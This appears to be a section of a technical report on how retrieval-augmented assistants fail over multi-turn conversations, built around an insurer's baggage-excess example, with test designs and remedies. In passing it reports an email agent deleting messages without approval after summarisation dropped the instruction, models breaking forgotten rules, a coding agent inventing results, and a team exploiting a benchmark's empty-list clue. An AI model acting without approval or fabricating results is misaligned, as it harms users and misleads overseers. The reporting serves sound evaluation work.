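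The update had therefore reached the model's final layer, but the model still gave the old answer. A probe alone can't show that the model would normally use this information, so the researchers also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word. In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher in wrong answers than in right ones. Redirecting attention to the current value raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.7% to 88.6%, which supports the view that the errors came from selecting the wrong value.

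Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a simplified one-layer model. If the current value has attention score $s_c$ and the $k$ old values have scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{current value})}{P(\text{any old value})} = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}},$$

where $T$ controls how strongly the model favours higher scores. If all the scores are equal and there are three old values, the model selects the current one only a quarter of the time. In the insurer's history, "£50" could appear in the passage from turn 2, in the assistant's reply and in a later summary, while "£75" appears only in the new passage.

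Repeating the old value close to the question made the problem worse. Qwen gave an old value in 75.5% to 94.5% of these conversations, although the wording of the repetition could suggest that the user had returned to the old preference. When the researchers marked the repeated value as historical, the rate fell to 25.5%. In a summary, it is therefore safer to write "The excess was £50 until March" than "£50 excess".

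A single policy change should be much easier for a strong model. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly in a simple test with 256 old values. But complicated histories remain hard. In warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the current state correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although nine of the Opus replies reached the length limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when given only the final state. The researchers could not probe these closed models, so their errors may have a different cause.

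For a tester, the practical consequence is that a log showing "£75" in the prompt does not prove that the assistant used it.

### What happens when the application removes the text

After source text is deleted, replies sometimes acknowledge that the information is missing. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude condense 2,000 pharmacology facts from about 111,000 characters to a summary of about 3,000 characters. When they asked for particular facts, 40% of the answers were correct, 60% were acknowledgements that the information was missing, and none was wrong.

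The 40% is unlikely to be the share of all 2,000 facts that survived, because the facts averaged about 55 characters and the summary had room for only about 54 of them in full. The questions may have been weighted towards facts that the summary kept, or Claude may have known some of the answers from training. The absence of wrong answers is a more useful result than the 40%.

The same paper reports a less reassuring result for instructions. Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual project rules, such as deploying only in EU regions, in an 88-turn conversation and summarised it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the rules remained after one round of summarising, 62% after two and 46% after three. The model continued confidently and broke the rules that were missing from the summaries.

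*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an agent that could delete emails. The user asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the application summarised the conversation. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. In the wider tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

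The insurer's customer might mention at turn 1 that they have the Standard plan. If a summary of the conversation omits this, the search at turn 4 may return the Premium policy, and the assistant may quote that policy's £25 excess.

#### Why models admit some gaps and guess at others

A missing fact is easy to notice when someone asks about it directly and no trace of it remains, which probably explains the honest answers about pharmacology. Nobody asked the other models about the missing project rules or the email instruction, so they had no reason to look for a gap during their tasks.

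A summary that keeps a conclusion without its source is more likely to mislead. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) gave models small calculations, such as the cost of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, and led them to a wrong total of $55 instead of $46. Kwon then replaced the conversation with a short note and told the models where the error was, without giving the answer. When the note contained only the wrong total, the models could not redo the calculation. Four of the eight repeated the total as fact, though they declined to answer when the note was empty.

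The paper's subtitle, *A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One*, applies to conclusions that are wrong. A summary of the insurer's that keeps a correct "£75" without the clause is more useful than an empty one.

The reply format also matters. The OpenAI and Anthropic models declined when Kwon let them answer freely. When they had to fill in a required field with no option for "unknown", they entered the wrong total in 72% to 100% of cases. They never entered it when the note was empty, but an empty note contains no wrong total to repeat. The required field in Setiawan's experiment, by contrast, accepted "abstain".

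Miao, Zhu and Jiang (2026), in *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction*, found a similar effect when they gave models the same notes for two tasks. A model translated an English message into another language, the application deleted the original, and the model then worked from the translation. In Spanish, the "exhausted" in "I was exhausted" becomes "agotado" for a man and "agotada" for a woman, even if the message never mentioned gender. A later reader can't tell whether the customer stated their gender or the translator chose it.

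The models recovered 90.0% of the details that users had stated when given the original message, but 34.2% when given only the translation. When they could answer "not stated", they often did, and 89.8% of the details they did assert were correct, compared with only 62.1% when they wrote a handover email instead. An email has to refer to each person somehow, and the writer may use "he" or "she" without considering whether the evidence supports it.

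Models also differ in how readily they guess. In Kwon's test, these differences were more closely related to a model's developer than to its size. The insurer should therefore test its own model in every format it uses, including chat replies and claim forms.

### Records that exist but do not come back

Some assistants store old turns outside the prompt and search them when needed, so a fact missing from the prompt may still be in the store. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts missing from the store from facts the search failed to return by comparing everything in the store with the search results. A judge model checks whether the store has any trace of the fact, whether the stored version keeps the important details, whether the search returned it, and whether the assistant used it. The earliest failed check identifies the kind of error.

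One of their tests stores a chain of separate facts. After drinking espresso, a person calls their mother, then plans a day trip, packs snacks and takes photographs. The test question is what happens after the espresso. A search for "espresso" easily finds the start of the chain, but the later facts don't contain that word. The insurer's assistant could have the same problem at turn 6, because "What would a £900 claim pay?" does not mention an excess.

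Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems and found that returning more records or using a stronger model helped little and sometimes made results worse. Retrieving the right record also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Chao and colleagues found that a system called LightMem retrieved the newer fact for 77.5% of direct questions about a change, but even when it did, its final answer was wrong 56.1% of the time.

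### Remedies and their measured effects

Adding dates to retrieved items is a good first step. When Hu and Ramachandran added a date and source to both the old and the current item, accuracy rose from 37–49% to 72–95%, with the two larger models reaching 90% and 95%. Removing the old item raised accuracy to 95–100% at every model size. Instructing the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes increased their reliance on the old value.

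An expiry rule can automate this removal by discarding passages that are past their end date before they reach the model. The 95–100% figure is best treated as an upper limit for such a rule, since the researchers always removed the right item and real documents may have wrong or missing dates. The insurer should also archive old policies, because some customers may still be covered under them. If the rule discards the only matching passage, the software should give the model the reason for the empty result.

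The assistant should search again before it uses a price, limit or deadline from an earlier turn, since these can change mid-conversation. Liu and colleagues found that agents often ignored an alert, which suggests that the software should enforce this search. Keeping the prompt up to date need not increase token use. In the GLM 5.2 runs, Concord used about 390,000 tokens, compared with 409,000 without any notice and 663,000 with the side-by-side view.

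The application can also repeat the current value just before the question. In Guo and colleagues' test, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 5% to 98%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 42% to 65%. It requires an application that can look up the current value, as an insurer's could from a table of excesses.

#### Correcting conclusions drawn from the old fact

Concord corrects retrieved text but not the conclusions the agent has already drawn from it. If the assistant used the £50 excess to calculate a payout of £850, that payout stays in the history after Concord corrects the policy passage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, address this problem by linking each stored fact to the conclusions that depend on it.

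When new evidence replaces a fact, PACMI follows these links and changes the status of each record. For the insurer, the £50 excess would become "superseded", the £850 payout would become "needs verification", and a decision to claim based on that payout would become "historical only". The system keeps the original text, so it can still answer questions about what the excess used to be.

On 300 questions, the full system made 3 errors. Without the step that follows the links, it made 11, but this difference was not statistically significant. Under an uncorrected exact McNemar test, a non-significant result is possible only if the two versions failed on entirely different questions ($p \approx 0.057$). The benchmark also supplied the links. A real assistant would have to work out for itself that the £850 came from the £50, and the experiment did not test this.

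Chao and colleagues tried a related approach that decides which stored facts are still valid as soon as new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall STALE score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and resisting false premises. On questions that required applying a change without a hint, the model scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

#### Keeping what a summary needs

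A summary should keep each conclusion along with its source. When Kwon told models to save the prices and quantities instead of the total, the models corrected the error in 49% to 88% of cases. The insurer's assistant can usually retrieve its source again, so a short reference may be enough, such as "Excess £75 (baggage policy, section 4, retrieved at turn 2)".

Customer instructions need separate treatment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept them in a list outside the summary and retained over 90% of them. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 in 100 to 13. Because some deletions still occurred, the insurer should still block important actions in software.

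### Testing the three cases

Each test adapts the eight-turn script and compares it with a clean arm in which the current policy is available throughout.

To simulate an outdated index, the tester replaces the current policy with the old one at turns 4 and 5. In one version, the old policy has no date. In another, it shows an end date and the prompt gives today's date, so the assistant can tell that the policy has expired. Repeating £50 without a warning counts as fabrication only in that version. A third version returns both policies and gives the old one the later upload date, to test whether the assistant wrongly uses upload dates to decide which policy is current.

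The test of a mid-conversation change deliberately introduces the excess before turn 4:

1. At turn 2, the customer asks for the excess, and the search returns the old policy with £50.
2. Before turn 4, the tester replaces the old policy in the index with the current one and clears any cached results.
3. At turn 4, the customer asks again. The tester logs whether the assistant searches and whether the search returns £75.
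4. At turn 6, half of the runs ask, "What would a £900 claim pay?" The other half ask, "With the £50 excess, what would a £900 claim pay?"
5. The tester repeats the test with an alert about the change, and again with the old passage removed from the history.

The tester should report runs with and without a new search separately. If the assistant answers wrongly without searching again, the cause is probably its decision not to search. If it answers wrongly after the search returned £75, the cause is probably the selection problem in CICM. The assistant's own "£50" from turn 2 stays in the conversation after the passage is removed, so it may still affect later answers.

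In the test for removed text, the search at turn 2 returns the current policy, and the tester replaces the history before turn 4 with one of the versions below. The search at turn 4 must time out, because a successful search would restore the missing text and hide the loss.

| What the history contains | Good reply at turn 4 |
|---|---|
| The full passage | £75 |
| Nothing about the excess | An honest report that the search failed |
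| "Excess £50", with no source | An honest report, or £50 with a clear warning |
| "Excess £75 (baggage policy, section 4)" | £75, with a note that the assistant could not check it again |

The tester should repeat these runs with a claim form that requires an excess, once with an "unknown" option and once without. The tester could also run the insurer's real summariser on the recorded conversation to check whether the summary keeps the £75, its source and the customer's plan.

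If the assistant uses a separate store of past turns, the tester can apply the checks from MemFail to each wrong answer. If the £75 is in the store but the search did not return it, the insurer should improve the search, because a better summary would not have helped.

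## What a failed turn does to later answers

A failed search at turn 4 can still cause a wrong answer at turn 8, even after several turns in which search has worked. In the insurer's conversation, the correct answers at turn 6 (£825) and turn 8 (£75) depend on the lost-baggage excess, but the answer at turn 7 doesn't.

### How the error travels

The simplest way a failed turn can affect later answers is for the assistant to treat its earlier wrong answer as fact. If it wrote "The excess is £50" at turn 4, that sentence is still in the prompt at turn 6, and the assistant subtracts £50 from £900. This can happen even if the search at turn 6 returns the current policy, because the prompt then contains both figures and the assistant may use the wrong one.

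The wrong figure can also end up in the next search query. The rewriter uses the conversation to complete "What would a £900 claim pay?" and might produce "payout on a £900 lost-baggage claim with a £50 excess". If the replaced policy is still in the index, that query may match it better than the current policy, and the search then returns a passage that confirms the mistake. This is less likely at turn 8 because the customer's question is already complete.

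An agent may also stop searching, for one of two reasons. If it made up a £50 excess earlier, the history already seems to contain the answer. If it reported a failed search, it may treat the search tool as still down and repeat that report at turn 6 without trying again. Turn 7 helps to distinguish these cases because the history has no answer to its unrelated question. An agent that skipped the search only because the history seemed to contain the answer should search at turn 7, while one that treats the tool as unavailable won't.

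Finally, the system may never fetch the missing passage in later turns. At turn 6, a pipeline that searches only for the current question might look up how the insurer pays claims and find the claims procedure, which doesn't mention the excess. This does no harm in the clean arm, where the assistant's reply at turn 4 already gives the excess as £75. In the faulted arm, the figure is nowhere in the prompt, even if the assistant was honest at turn 4.

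| Route | Turn 6 | Turn 7 | Turn 8 | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads the wrong answer | £850 | Right | £50 or £75 | The search returned £75, but the assistant used £50 |
| Searches with the wrong figure | £850 | Right | Usually £75 | "£50" appears in the query at turn 6 |
| Trusts the history and doesn't search | £850 | Right | £50 | A search at turn 7 only |
| Assumes the search is still down | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | No searches after turn 5 |
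| Never fetches the missing passage | Refusal, £900 or a guess | Right | £75 | A search at turn 6, but no passage with the excess |

The entries are predictions. One conversation can combine several routes. For example, the assistant could reread the wrong figure of £50 at turn 6, state a wrong payout of £850, and then have both figures in its history at turn 8.

No published experiment appears to have cut off retrieval at a chosen turn of a RAG conversation, restored it and scored the later turns. Running the insurer's clean and faulted arms would do this. Xiao and colleagues followed a planted error for 12 turns, but their assistants used a separate memory and the error did not come from a failed search. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from conversations where researchers did not deliberately cause a failure, tasks without retrieval, and studies of the next step after a tool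 error.

### How much conversations lose without an injected failure

A tester first needs to know how much accuracy a RAG system loses just because information arrives over several turns. Handa and Azad (2026) measured this loss in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, using 750 questions that require facts from several documents. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and seven retrieval methods, plus a control without retrieval.

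One question asks who married a man who starred in *Marcus Welby, M.D.* In the whole version, the system receives this question as written. In the joined version, it receives the same information as a list of conversational clues in one message. In the spread version, the simulated user gives the clues over successive messages, first asking who married someone, then saying that this person's husband starred in something, and then naming the programme. The system searches at every turn, using either all of the user's messages so far or only the newest one.

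The scores below are averages across models, retrieval methods and datasets, calculated from the paper's results. F1, the word-overlap score, runs from 0 to 100 here.

| How the question arrived | Mean F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 43.6 | – |
| Joined | 37.8 | 13% |
| Spread, searching with all messages | 38.5 | 11.7% |
| Spread, searching with the newest message | 36.5 | 16.3% |

The loss reached 21% for one retrieval method that searched with only the newest message. A second scoring method, which used a model to judge whether answers were correct, gave similar losses for the three models it covered.

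The version that joined the clues together did about as badly as the one that spread them over several turns, so rewording the question accounts for most of the average loss. Keyword search lost the most from rewording, 11.7 points, and regained 5.2 when it could search several times. Three methods that first extract names or keywords from the query lost only 1.4 to 2.8 points. One of them lost another 3.4 points when the clues arrived over several turns.

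The scoring also favored the spread version. Each conversation received the score of its best answer and ended as soon as an answer was exactly right. A wrong answer therefore did not lower the score if the model later corrected it, and the model had no chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one. This scoring works for comparing ways to ask a question, but it can't measure recovery.

#### Evidence that the search found but the model did not use

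Answers can be worse when a question is spread across a conversation, even if the searches find every supporting passage. Handa and Azad compared 54,876 matched pairs in which the searches retrieved all the evidence for both the whole question and the spread version. Mean F1 was 73.7 for the whole questions and 62.1 for the spread ones, a loss of 11.6 points. The loss ranged from 4.0 points for Gemma-4-31B to 19.0 for Qwen3-14B.

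The paper concludes that models fail to combine evidence from different turns, but missing passages may explain part of the loss. According to the paper's formula, the prompt at each turn contains the earlier questions and answers but only the newest passages, so a passage found at turn 2 may be missing at turn 4, when the model needs it. When the system searched with all messages, the last search found 51.3% of the supporting passages and all searches together found 55.8%, so most of the evidence found was usually still in the prompt at the end. When it searched with only the newest message, the figures were 43.2% and 61.0%, so missing passages could matter much more.

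One conversation in the paper shows how an earlier reply can replace a lost passage. The user wants to know when a *Real Housewives* series began but only gradually reveals that it is the one set in Atlanta.

| Turn | What the search returned | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated passages | Asked for more details |
| 2 | The New York and Atlanta series | Mentioned both start dates, but chose New York's |
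| 3 | The same unrelated passages as at turn 1 | Asked for more details |
| 4 | A radio station in Georgia, and nothing on the series | Gave the correct date for Atlanta |

Turn 3 is a failed turn in the middle of a conversation that nobody injected. The model handled the failure well and recovered at the next turn. None of the passages at turn 4 was about the series, so the model probably took the date from its own reply at turn 2, though it may also have known it from training. If that reply had given only the New York date, the model might have had nothing to correct itself with.

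The clean arm's £825 at turn 6 may likewise depend entirely on the assistant's own reply at turn 4.

#### Less consistent answers

Spreading a question over turns also made the answers less consistent. Handa and Azad ran every question five times and measured the gap between the good runs (the 90th percentile) and the bad ones (the 10th). With retrieval, the gap grew 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, because scores fell by 8.2 points in the bad runs and 1.9 in the good ones.

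An average can hide this inconsistency. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, but the gap between its good and bad runs nearly doubled.

#### Repeating earlier information

Repeating what the user has already said recovers some of the loss. Handa and Azad tested this with three models, either by repeating all the clues in a final message or by having every new message repeat all the earlier ones. The figures below are for searches using the newest message, which included the repeated clues.

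| How the method searches | Loss recovered by a final summary | Loss recovered by repeating at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts names or keywords first (three methods) | 92–123% | 94–117% |
| Uses the wording or its embedding (three methods) | 7–39% in this group and keyword search | 38–49% |
| Keyword search | Within the same 7–39% | None; it did worse |

A figure above 100% means the system did better than it did with the whole question. Because its search uses embeddings, the insurer should expect partial recovery at best.

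The simulated users repeated only true information, but a summary of the insurer's conversation could also repeat the assistant's incorrect £50, putting it in both the prompt and the search query. The application should therefore repeat what the customer said, such as that the claim is for lost baggage under the Standard plan, and take figures only from passages it has just retrieved.

### What happens right after a mishandled turn

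The largest measured drop after a mishandled turn comes from a benchmark without retrieval. *DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) converts 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a manufacturer into 1,676 conversations in which a model guides a machine operator through a flowchart one step at a time. The prompt contains the whole flowchart, so the model never has to search for it.

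In half of the conversations, the operator sometimes reports something the flowchart doesn't cover. In one example, a step in the flowchart is to check whether a part sits correctly on an insert. The operator confirms that it does, but adds that the insert is cracked. The model should say that the procedure doesn't cover this, or ask for clarification. The operator then continues along the original path regardless of the model's reply.

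The ten models invented a step in response to only 2.2% to 8.6% of these remarks. In 15.7% to 67.4% of cases, they named a real step that the remark gave no reason to take, which Gil de Avalle and colleagues call "forced mapping". Quoting the £35 excess for delayed baggage to a customer who asked about lost baggage is a similar error, because the figure comes from a real document but doesn't answer the question.

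The models named the correct next step in 1.0% to 9.1% of cases at the turn right after either mistake, compared with 70.1% to 85.0% in conversations without such remarks.

#### Could selection explain the drop?

As with the insurer's fabrications at turn 4, the models may have made these mistakes mainly in conversations that were already hard for them. The paper doesn't report their accuracy after remarks they handled well, which would be the best check of this. It reports only that after those remarks, models wrongly declined to name a step in at most 0.5% of cases.

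The published figures do allow a rough test. Let $f$ be the share of remarks that a model mishandled, $r$ its accuracy at the next turn after those, and $s$ its accuracy in undisturbed conversations. If mishandling a remark did no harm, accuracy over all the turns that follow a remark would still average about $s$. The accuracy $x$ after well-handled remarks would then have to be

$$x = \frac{s - f r}{1 - f}.$$

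For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this gives an accuracy of $(0.840 - 0.280 \times 0.010)/0.720 \approx 1.16$. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so selection can't explain the whole drop.

| Model | Remarks mishandled | Right at the next turn | Right in undisturbed conversations | Accuracy needed after well-handled remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.0% | 1.0% | 84.0% | 116% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41.7% | 9.1% | 75.4% | 123% |
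| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7% | 4.4% | 85.0% | 104% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 26.1% | 3.0% | 70.3% | 94% |

The result is above 100% for all ten models except Nemotron 3 Super. The calculation assumes that the turns after a remark are about as easy as other turns. Gil de Avalle and colleagues find that later turns are easier, which would make selection an even weaker explanation. Some of the drop may still be due to selection, in which case 1% to 9% overstates the damage from the mistake itself.

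The damage may also be brief. In a simple before-and-after comparison, accuracy was higher after the remarks, which the researchers attribute to the extra context at later turns. An increase would be hard to explain if every mishandled remark ruined the rest of the conversation. The researchers scored recovery only at the very next turn, so they have no result comparable to the insurer's turn 8.

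The most likely explanation is that the model tracks its position in the flowchart from its own replies. After naming a wrong step, it may continue from there while the operator is still at the original one. An assistant that calculates from the £50 excess it stated earlier makes the same kind of mistake, but a wrong excess affects only the answers that depend on it, whereas a wrong position in a flowchart affects every later step.

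#### A parallel from conversations about images

Work on images suggests that telling a model to re-examine its evidence can help. In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 4,992 six-turn conversations in which a scripted user makes a false claim about a picture at turn 3. Accuracy fell sharply over turns 3 to 5 and recovered considerably at turn 6, when the user told the model to look closely at the image again.

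The image was available throughout, whereas the insurer's assistant doesn't have the current policy until it searches. The false claim also came from the user, not from a failed lookup. The result therefore supports checking the source again, but it is not enough to estimate how well that would work for documents.

### Later turns and unanswerable questions in the MTRAG contest

Task 8 of SemEval-2026, a contest for language-processing systems, built on the two MTRAG benchmarks and included questions that the documents can't answer. Separate tracks scored retrieval, answers based on reference passages given to the systems, and answers based on retrieved passages.

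Lupart and colleagues ranked second of 38 teams in retrieval, but 20th of 29 when answering from their own search results and 23rd of 26 when answering from the reference passages. They attribute the low ranks mainly to not handling unanswerable questions explicitly. The official score accounts for whether a reply admits that the answer is missing. Without that adjustment, their score with retrieved passages rose from 0.49 to 0.56.

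Their system mostly avoided unsupported claims even when the documents lacked the answer, but it didn't always say that information was missing. Leaving this out could also cause problems later in the conversation. If the insurer's assistant responds at turn 4 with general information about baggage claims, the history contains neither the excess nor any sign that the assistant still has to find it.

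Lupart and colleagues also found that their answers got worse at later turns, while retrieval showed no clear decline. This suggests the model had trouble using the conversation or the passages. It isn't evidence that errors carry over between turns, because the contest supplied the conversation up to the final question, so no system had its own earlier mistakes in its input.

#### When an empty list gives the answer away

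*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 97 unanswerable questions in the track with reference passages came with an empty list of passages. The team's system, which won the track, used this unintended clue by replacing its reply with "I don't have an answer" whenever the list was empty, and this rule scored perfectly on those questions.

The paper itself criticises this flaw. High scores on these questions are weak evidence of performance on near misses, such as the passages on delayed baggage. The team's lead over the best single model also nearly disappeared on answerable questions (0.785 compared with 0.782).

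The flaw does, however, provide a test of how models handle empty results during a conversation. Without the rule, a 7-billion-parameter model that the team had trained replied that it had no answer in only 54% of these cases, and a 32-billion-parameter model did substantially worse. The rule, a line of ordinary code, was more reliable than either model. The insurer can use the same kind of rule at turn 4, with a fixed reply saying that the search found nothing. The application should also record the question so that it can search again later.

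### Whether to keep the failed exchange

When a search returns an error, the application can leave the failed call in the conversation or remove it, and it can add a note in several places. Woo and colleagues tested these choices by comparing five versions of the same conversation on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

| Version | Failed call and its result | Added text |
|---|---|---|
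| Unchanged | Kept | None |
| Guidance with the error | Kept | A sentence of advice after the error message |
| Note in an earlier message | Removed | A note and advice, usually at the end of the user's request |
| Note in a new turn | Kept | The same note and advice, in a user turn after the failure |
| Note without the failed call | Removed | The same note and advice, in a new user turn |

The note lists the tool, its arguments and the error. It also says that retrying the same call should work if the error is temporary, or tells the model to stop and inform the user if the error is permanent.

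The advice is often necessary because models don't reliably retry on their own. With the conversation unchanged, five of the six models in the first experiment retried the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. When the error appeared in a note instead, the same five acted correctly almost every time.

Two Llama models usually kept calling tools after a permanent error if the application had removed the failed call from the conversation. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of unchanged conversations, but in only 2% when the application removed the failed call and added a note about the failure to the earlier message. It stopped every time when the call stayed and the note came in a new turn. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B never stopped in 60 cases, even with a more strongly worded note telling it not to call any tool again. It stopped in 59 of 60 when a new user turn followed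 the failed exchange.

For most other models, the choice mattered less. Without those two Llama models, keeping the call and removing it gave almost identical results in the artificial scenarios. Woo and colleagues also tested two Qwen models on histories from real coding sessions:

| Correct next action | Unchanged | Failed call removed | Failed call kept, note in a new turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 45.6% | 57.8% |
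| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 21% | 51.1% | 55.6% |

Keeping the call had a statistically significant advantage only for the first model, and that advantage was no longer significant under a stricter way of counting correct actions. These histories came from just six sessions.

Adding the note in a new turn raised success after explicit errors by 10.5 to 14.2 percentage points on complete tasks from *When Tools Fail*, but made no measurable difference on Kraishan's. In a small test, a coding agent without permission to read its data reported the problem in all 12 runs with the note, but wrote a file of invented results in 5 of 12 runs without it.

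These results cover only what a model does immediately after a failed call. The note was also temporary, because the next request contained the failure in its original form. Woo and colleagues leave later turns to future work, so their results don't show what a model does at turn 6 about a search that failed at turn 4.

### The first turn after retrieval returns

The evidence nevertheless suggests that the insurer should first try forcing a new search at turn 6 before the assistant answers, as with expired evidence. Only a new call can show whether the service is working again. Repeating the policy search is harmless because it only reads documents, unlike a tool that submits a claim.

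The application should also repeat the search that failed at turn 4, because the query for turn 6 may not retrieve the excess. To do this, it must keep a list of unanswered questions, which it can build from error messages, empty results and replies marked `retrieval_status: FAILED`.

The failed exchange should stay in the history, with a note beside the customer's new question. For example:

> The policy search failed at turn 4 and now works again. The passage below answers the question about the lost-baggage excess. Treat any earlier figure for this excess as unchecked.

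Keeping the exchange seems safer given the results for the Llama models. It also lets the assistant openly correct its earlier figure, for example, "The excess is £75, not £50 as I said earlier, so a £900 claim would pay £825."

The note should use fixed wording and not copy the error message. Woo and colleagues warn that text from a tool gains authority when it appears in a user turn, so an error message containing instructions could mislead the model. The query rewriter should leave out any figure the note marks as unchecked.

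None of this works unless the application detects that turn 4 failed. If the search returned the replaced policy with a success status, no question goes on the list and no note appears. The insurer then depends on the new search alone.

The insurer can test these measures by copying each faulted conversation at the end of turn 5 and continuing it in four ways:

| Change at turn 6 | What a better answer at turn 6 would suggest |
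|---|---|
| None | – |
| Repeat the failed search and add the passage | The assistant lacked the evidence |
| Add the passage and the note | The note helps the assistant to disregard its earlier answer |
| Add the passage and remove turns 4 and 5 | The earlier exchange was still doing harm |

The tester should compare the version that adds only the passage with no change, and compare every other version with the passage-only one. All four share the same first five turns, so differences in the assistant's reply at turn 4 can't distort the comparison. Turn 7 tests whether the note makes the assistant too cautious about unrelated questions, and turn 8 tests whether the correction still holds two turns after the note. If repeating the search alone restores the clean arm's accuracy at turns 6 and 8, the insurer can leave the note out.

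## Finding the turn that caused a wrong answer

At turn 6 of the insurer's faulted conversation, the assistant gives the payout as £850 instead of £825 because it subtracts the £50 excess that it took from the replaced policy at turn 4. The search at turn 6 worked, and the subtraction is correct for that excess. If the insurer mistook this for an arithmetic error at turn 6, it might switch to a model that is better at sums, which would still give £850.

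A tester can find the responsible turn by repairing one turn at a time, letting the conversation continue from there, and checking whether the final answer changes. This takes more work than reading the transcript, but reading is often misleading.

### Why reading the transcript can mislead

Suppose the customer asks at turn 5 where to send the claim form, and the assistant gives the address of a closed office from the old policy. Someone who knows the office has closed will notice this mistake first, because "The excess is £50" looks like an ordinary answer. But the wrong address doesn't affect the payout.

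Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how often the first visible mistake matters. They restarted coding agents from many points in failed runs and estimated

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t),$$

the probability that the agent still succeeds if it continues from the history $h_t$ after step $t$. If step $t$ ruined the run, $V(h_t)$ is much lower than $V(h_{t-1})$. Four judge models read 47 failed runs and named the first mistake in each. At 66% of the steps they named, the probability of success did not fall, and only 7 of their 188 answers picked out the step with the largest drop. The estimates could have missed small drops, but two of the judges also found a "first mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs.

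The last step before a failure may not be the one that caused it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a support agent that issues a refund it should have refused. The call that pays the money only carries out a decision made in the previous step. Yet Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always blames the last step matched the labels in published tests in 67% to 96% of cases. The same rule did little better than chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step. A method may therefore score well on such a test only because it has learned where the labels usually fall.

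### Repairing one search and rerunning the rest

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested whether diagnostic methods can find a faulty search when the researchers already know which one it is. Their agents answered questions that need several searches in a row. In one, the agent has to name the president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's birth country. It has to find Indonesia first, then East Timor, then the president's name.

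The researchers took runs with correct answers, put a fault at a chosen search and resumed the agent at the next one. This let them see how the agent reacted to the fault, whereas editing the finished record would have left the later searches unchanged. The reaction matters because agents often recover. With whole-passage faults on three-search questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered correctly in 82% to 84% of runs, so only the remaining failures needed a diagnosis.

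Pothuru and colleagues compared four methods for finding the search that caused a wrong answer. A coverage check picks out the first search whose passages lack the words of the correct final answer. A judge model reads the whole record. Two repair tests rerun one search at a time against clean documents, starting with the earliest, and pick out the first search whose repair gives the right answer. One repair test keeps the later searches as recorded, while the other lets the agent redo them.

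The whole-passage faults were empty results, off-topic documents, and added false or outdated claims. In a separate set of runs, the researchers changed a single fact in a relevant passage. The table shows how often each method identified the right search.

| Method | Whole-passage fault at search 1 / 2 / 3 | Changed fact at search 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage check | 91% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
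| Judge model | 26% / 25% / 43% | 43% / 49% / 57% |
| Repair, keep later searches | 51% / 25% / 48% | 88% / 59% / not tested |
| Repair, redo later searches | Not tested | 92% / 14% / not tested |

The coverage check almost always identifies the first search as the cause, because early passages rarely contain the final answer. Its 91% and 100% are therefore not evidence that it can locate the faulty search. The repair tests are also biased towards early searches, since they stop at the first repair that works. When a fact was changed at the second search, the gap between the judge (49%) and the better repair test (59%) could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.33$).

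Each percentage comes from 21 to 91 failures, and different questions failed at each position, so the table does not show how accuracy changes with position alone. All four methods also received the correct answer, which operators usually lack outside testing. The paper defines a score for naming the type of failure (retrieval, tool use or answering) but does not report results for it or break down the accuracy by individual fault, such as empty or outdated passages.

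The 14% probably arises because the tester reruns every later search after repairing an earlier one. If the fault is at the second search and the tester repairs the first, rerunning the second against clean documents removes the fault, and the tester wrongly attributes it to the first search. Shah describes the same problem with rerunning an agent's decisions, and handles it by choosing the latest step at which a rerun still changes the outcome.

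Keeping the later steps causes the opposite error, because they may still contain the effects of the fault. If the insurer's tester replaced the passage at turn 4 but kept the recorded reply, "The excess is £50" would still be in the history at turn 6. After a repair, the tester should therefore let the assistant write new replies but keep every other faulty search returning its faulty result.

### Conversations with several errors

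A failed conversation often contains several errors, and some of them cause others. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) map these relationships in *EDGE* by comparing many failed runs. They draw an arrow from one kind of error to another if the first usually comes earlier and the second is more common in runs that contain the first. To test an arrow, they repair the first error, continue the run and check whether the second error becomes less frequent.

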